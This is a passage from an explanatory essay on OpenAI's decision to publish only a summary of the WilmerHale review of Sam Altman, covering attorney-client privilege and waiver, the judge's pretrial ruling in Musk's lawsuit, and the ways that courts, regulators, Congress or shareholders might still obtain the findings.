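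OpenAI responded the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It said the decision followed an investigation but did not publish the findings or give specific reasons. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked for it to be removed.

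Outsiders cannot settle these disputes from what OpenAI has released. As in March 2024, the company referred to trust but withheld the details. But a rule that every such review must be public would have meant publishing allegations that three employees deny. Part of the researchers' complaint was that OpenAI had not properly told them its reasons, which it could have done privately.

A review of a technical incident is easier to publish because much of the evidence is logs and transcripts, which other researchers can reanalyse, perhaps reaching a different answer. Engineers elsewhere can also use the results. A judgement on a person's conduct depends more on disputed recollections, on which witnesses the investigators believed and on the standard they applied. Publishing it can harm the accused and the colleagues who spoke about him, and even a long report may not let readers repeat the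 assessment.

The Hugging Face attack also raised questions about people's conduct that transcripts of the agents' activity would not answer. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

Outsiders have a much better claim to know how WilmerHale assessed Altman than to know what was in a researcher's personnel file, because Altman runs the company and OpenAI used the review to explain why he should keep running it.

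## OpenAI's reasons for withholding more, and the test in court

OpenAI has said very little about why it published only a summary of the review. While WilmerHale was still at work, a spokesperson told *Time* that the company could not disclose specific details until the review was complete. That reason no longer applied from 8 March 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) reported that OpenAI confirmed that day that it would reveal nothing beyond its blog post. The article reported no explanation for the decision.

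### What OpenAI has said

Taylor and Altman held a press call that Friday. Taylor said the review had concluded that the prior board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, a digest of a news report. That went slightly further than the written summary, which had said only that the directors acted within their discretion. Altman thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for a thorough investigation and told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over".

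Nobody on the call seems to have mentioned that there was no written report. The digest says the lawyers submitted "their report" that day, and Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted that OpenAI had not released the full version.

The explanation, Farrow later reported, was that there had been "no need for a formal written report". This may have been true for Taylor and Summers, who had heard the lawyers several times and could decide without a document. It was less true for directors who joined later and had to supervise Altman. It also doesn't explain why the public account was so short, since OpenAI could have published a much longer one based on the briefings.

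Taylor and Summers suggested another reason in their *Economist* reply when they regretted that Toner kept revisiting issues the review had examined "rather than moving forward". A company that had nearly lost its whole staff would naturally want the matter closed. But critics had little to examine except the summary, and a fuller account might have settled some of their questions.

WilmerHale declined to comment when Bloomberg Law asked about the investigation in December 2023, and Taylor's spokeswoman offered no comment either. The other reasons given for OpenAI's silence come from outside lawyers or from general corporate practice. OpenAI may well have had them in mind, but it has not publicly relied on them.

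### Why companies keep investigations private

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer at Stradling who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that publicising an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. In the same article, published less than two weeks after WilmerHale was hired, Bloomberg Law identified whether the firm would write a report as a key question.

A common argument for keeping reviews private is that witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in the press. An employee who calls the chief executive a liar still has to work for him. This is a good argument against publishing interview notes, but a much weaker one against publishing findings, which need not identify who said what. OpenAI is also in a poor position to make this argument. Axios reported that during the inquiry, Altman's critics worried that current staff might fear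 reprisals if the lawyers did not grant them confidentiality. If the lawyers never promised confidentiality, publication would not break a promise, though some witnesses may have assumed that their interviews would stay private.

Another reason is fairness to the people named. An internal investigation has no judge, and the accused may never see the evidence or question the witnesses, so publishing its findings can damage someone who has had no proper chance to answer. OpenAI could redact the names of junior staff, but that would do little for Altman, Murati or the four directors, whom readers would recognise from the events. But those people are senior, and most of them have now given their own accounts under oath. The summary was itself hard on the prior directors, since OpenAI published the finding that they had acted without a full inquiry but none of the evidence for it.

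Legal risk is probably the best explanation for OpenAI's caution in March 2024. Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the summary came out, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry, which GZERO Media reported, was also under way. A detailed account of Altman's alleged lies could have helped both Musk and the SEC. But this reason is self-interested, and a nonprofit with a public mission needs a better one to keep the public uninformed indefinitely. It has also weakened since then because so much of the evidence came out in Musk's suit anyway.

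Secrecy can also damage a company's reputation. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law that if OpenAI were secretive, it "would seem like they have something to hide". Bloomberg Law itself suggested that regulators' scrutiny of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft could outweigh the usual preference for secrecy.

### How privilege works, and how a company loses it

Attorney-client privilege, the most technical of the usual reasons, applies only to communications made to get or give legal advice. What WilmerHale told Taylor and Summers in confidence would normally qualify. An opponent could argue that the review's main purpose was something other than legal advice. Gaugush, the Carlton Fields lawyer, hinted at this argument when he told Bloomberg Law that the investigation felt "more like a showpiece" to restore confidence.

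The privilege can also cover interviews with staff. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, at the company's direction, so that the lawyers can advise the company. Because the privilege belongs to the company and not the employee, lawyers usually begin by warning the witness that the company may later disclose the conversation. This is another reason to doubt that the people WilmerHale interviewed were guaranteed secrecy.

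A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It often covers interview notes, and courts are especially reluctant to order disclosure of a lawyer's own impressions of a witness.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts. An email from Altman to a director does not become privileged because WilmerHale later read it, and a court can still make a witness describe a conversation they told the lawyers about. Musk's lawyers could therefore question Sutskever about his memo without seeing WilmerHale's notes.

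A client that publishes a document waives privilege over it and may also lose privilege over related material. If OpenAI published a long account of the findings, an opponent in court could argue that fairness required the company to hand over the interview notes and briefings behind them. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits such extended waivers when the disclosure is made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, but it does not directly cover press releases, where the law is less settled.

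A case involving Baylor University in Texas shows that the risk is real. Baylor hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to investigate how it handled reports of sexual assault. The firm reported orally, and in 2016 the university published a summary of the findings. A federal judge ruled the next year that Baylor had waived attorney-client privilege over the investigation by publishing the summary, although work-product protection still covered some of the lawyers' material. Baylor's summary was considerably more detailed than OpenAI's. A lawyer who knew the case would have had good reason to advise OpenAI to keep its announcement short.

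The same risks help explain why some investigators report orally. Privilege covers a spoken briefing as well as a written one, but a spoken briefing leaves no written report that someone could leak or send to the wrong person. If a court later finds that privilege was waived, the opponent has to reconstruct the findings from notes and the memories of those present. But the client also has no settled text to show new directors or check its public statements against.

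Privilege allows OpenAI to withhold the findings but is not a reason to do so, since OpenAI can waive it, as organisations that publish their investigations often do. Bloomberg Law mentions a civil rights audit of Starbucks that Covington & Burling published after the company was accused of racial bias. OpenAI also published its lawyers' conclusions on points it selected, while keeping the basis for them private. Some of the conclusions favoured the prior board, but overall they helped Altman. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the investigation had "found no wrongdoing", a claim that does not appear in the summary. Publishing a redacted account would only partly address this complaint, since a court could still treat it as a waiver of privilege.

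### Musk's motion and the judge's order

The dispute over selective disclosure reached court in 2026, as OpenAI prepared for trial in Musk's lawsuit. Musk asked the judge to keep the review out of evidence, even though it concerned Altman's honesty and might have seemed useful to Musk's case.

Musk's lawyers filed the request, a motion in limine, on 24 February. They argued that OpenAI planned to give the jury a one-sided summary of the review while limiting their ability to examine its scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves.

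Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists three objections from Musk: that the evidence was unduly prejudicial, that it rested on "selective privilege disclosures", and that it contained hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that what they say is true. OpenAI's press release was a clear example of hearsay, because the jury would have been reading the company's own account of what its lawyers had found.

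She granted the motion in part. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, which she called "neither surprising nor controversial". Defence witnesses could not say that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits: the resolutions to be adopted, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati.

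She reasoned that references to the scope or nature of the investigation would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". If an OpenAI witness had called the review independent, Musk's lawyers would have wanted to ask who chose Taylor and Summers, whom WilmerHale interviewed and why it wrote nothing down. OpenAI would have answered with its own evidence. The jury could have spent days on the quality of the review when its job was to decide Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission.

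The order was mainly about managing the trial. Gonzalez Rogers used the same phrase to limit evidence about Musk's company xAI and about an expert witness's family litigation. A closer parallel is her ruling on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring. She let OpenAI witnesses tell the jury that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general had decided. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk could not cross-examine them, and she thought this would make the evidence one-sided.

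In both instances, the judge stopped OpenAI from relying on the authority of an outside investigation that the jury had no good way to test. That lends some support to critics who say OpenAI expects people to trust the summary without giving them a way to check it. But she was ruling on what the jury should hear, so her decisions don't settle what OpenAI owes the public.

The judge did not find that the review was biased or inadequate, and she did not order OpenAI to disclose anything. Her ruling on the review did not decide whether it was privileged or whether OpenAI had waived the privilege by publishing the summary. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) has a headline that is a little too broad, since the jury could still hear that OpenAI had taken legal advice. In May the jury found for OpenAI.

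### Who could still obtain the findings

Another litigant could ask a court for WilmerHale's notes or question Taylor and Summers about the briefings. The judge would then have to rule on privilege and waiver, which Gonzalez Rogers did not need to do. Even if the litigant succeeded, the public might not see the evidence, because parties often exchange sensitive documents under confidentiality orders.

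The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a stronger claim to WilmerHale's findings than most private litigants do. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and a public charity (Foley & Lardner, 2024), and it is based in California. Both attorneys general investigated its restructuring around October 2025, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. It is unclear whether either office learned what WilmerHale had found. They can demand records from a charity, but OpenAI could still assert privilege. If it gave them the findings voluntarily, it might lose that privilege against everyone else. In 2012, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the idea that privilege can be waived for the government alone, so even a confidential briefing would carry some risk.

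Congress has more freedom. Its committees have long maintained that attorney-client privilege, which comes from judge-made law, does not bind them, although they often respect it. The House Oversight Committee has come closest to requesting the review, in its letter to Altman of 8 May 2026. The letter concerned conflicts of interest, including a proposal for OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million of his own money. The House committee set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's new board had set up to examine such conflicts, and for all documents since 2015 relating to the audit committee or to OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

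The letter does not mention WilmerHale or the review. It might still cover some of the review's records, because OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy when the review ended, and a briefing that discussed the policy would be a document or communication relating to it. The letter would mostly not cover findings about whether Altman lied to the prior board on other subjects. OpenAI could also decline the request unless the committee issued a subpoena. Wieder reported in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the letter, and no later answer appears to be public.

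The Securities and Exchange Commission could also investigate again. Six Republican state attorneys general have urged it to examine whether Altman pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owns, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Like the House inquiry, this investigation would cover the WilmerHale review only where the review dealt with his investments.

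Farrow suggested in his Decoder interview that shareholders might use Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law after OpenAI sold shares to the public. The law lets shareholders demand certain company records if they have a proper purpose. Existing shareholders can use it too, but a listing would create many more of them. Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that the company filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. By September, Altman was saying that it would not go public that year, according to Fortune. Shareholders would own part of the business, but the review's records may belong to the nonprofit that commissioned it. Shareholders would also have to overcome privilege.

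### What OpenAI could disclose without a report

OpenAI could begin by publishing records that already exist. The court order shows that there were board resolutions connected with the review, and there may also be minutes of the meetings where the lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers, or slides and outlines the lawyers used. This would be quick, and readers would get text written before anyone knew what would come out in court. It would also carry a high risk of waiving privilege, since briefing materials contain legal advice in its most direct form. The minutes might also be of limited use. Companies often keep them brief, and Farrow told Decoder that an OpenAI director apparently wanted to vote against the restructuring but was recorded in the minutes as abstaining. OpenAI disputes that account.

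A new written account would be closer to what critics have in mind. WilmerHale could use its notes and 30,000 documents to set out each main allegation, the evidence on both sides and the standard it applied. OpenAI could agree in advance not to edit the text. But the lawyers would be writing more than two years after their briefings and would know what witnesses had since said under oath, so readers could not easily tell whether a conclusion dated from March 2024 or had been adjusted to fit the testimony. OpenAI would also risk giving up privilege over much of the investigation.

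Releasing participants from any duty of confidentiality would be a smaller step. OpenAI has a poor record on such restrictions. Until 2024 it made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who broke them could lose their vested shares. Fortune reported that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed only to keep his. OpenAI stopped enforcing those terms after they became public in May 2024. A similar release for the review could let witnesses describe what the lawyers asked them and whether they had felt able to speak freely. Their accounts would still be partial, the angriest people would probably talk most, and only the lawyers and those they briefed could say what WilmerHale had concluded.

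The most ambitious option is a new review by someone whom neither Altman nor the current board had chosen alone, with a promise at the outset to publish a written report. The investigator could start from the sworn depositions and offer staff the confidentiality that critics said the first review lacked. But the review would be slow and expensive, and Sutskever, Murati and the former directors would have little reason to answer more questions, which a private investigator could not force them to do. It might establish more reliably whether Altman had misled the prior board, but it would not reveal what WilmerHale told Taylor and Summers before they decided to keep him.
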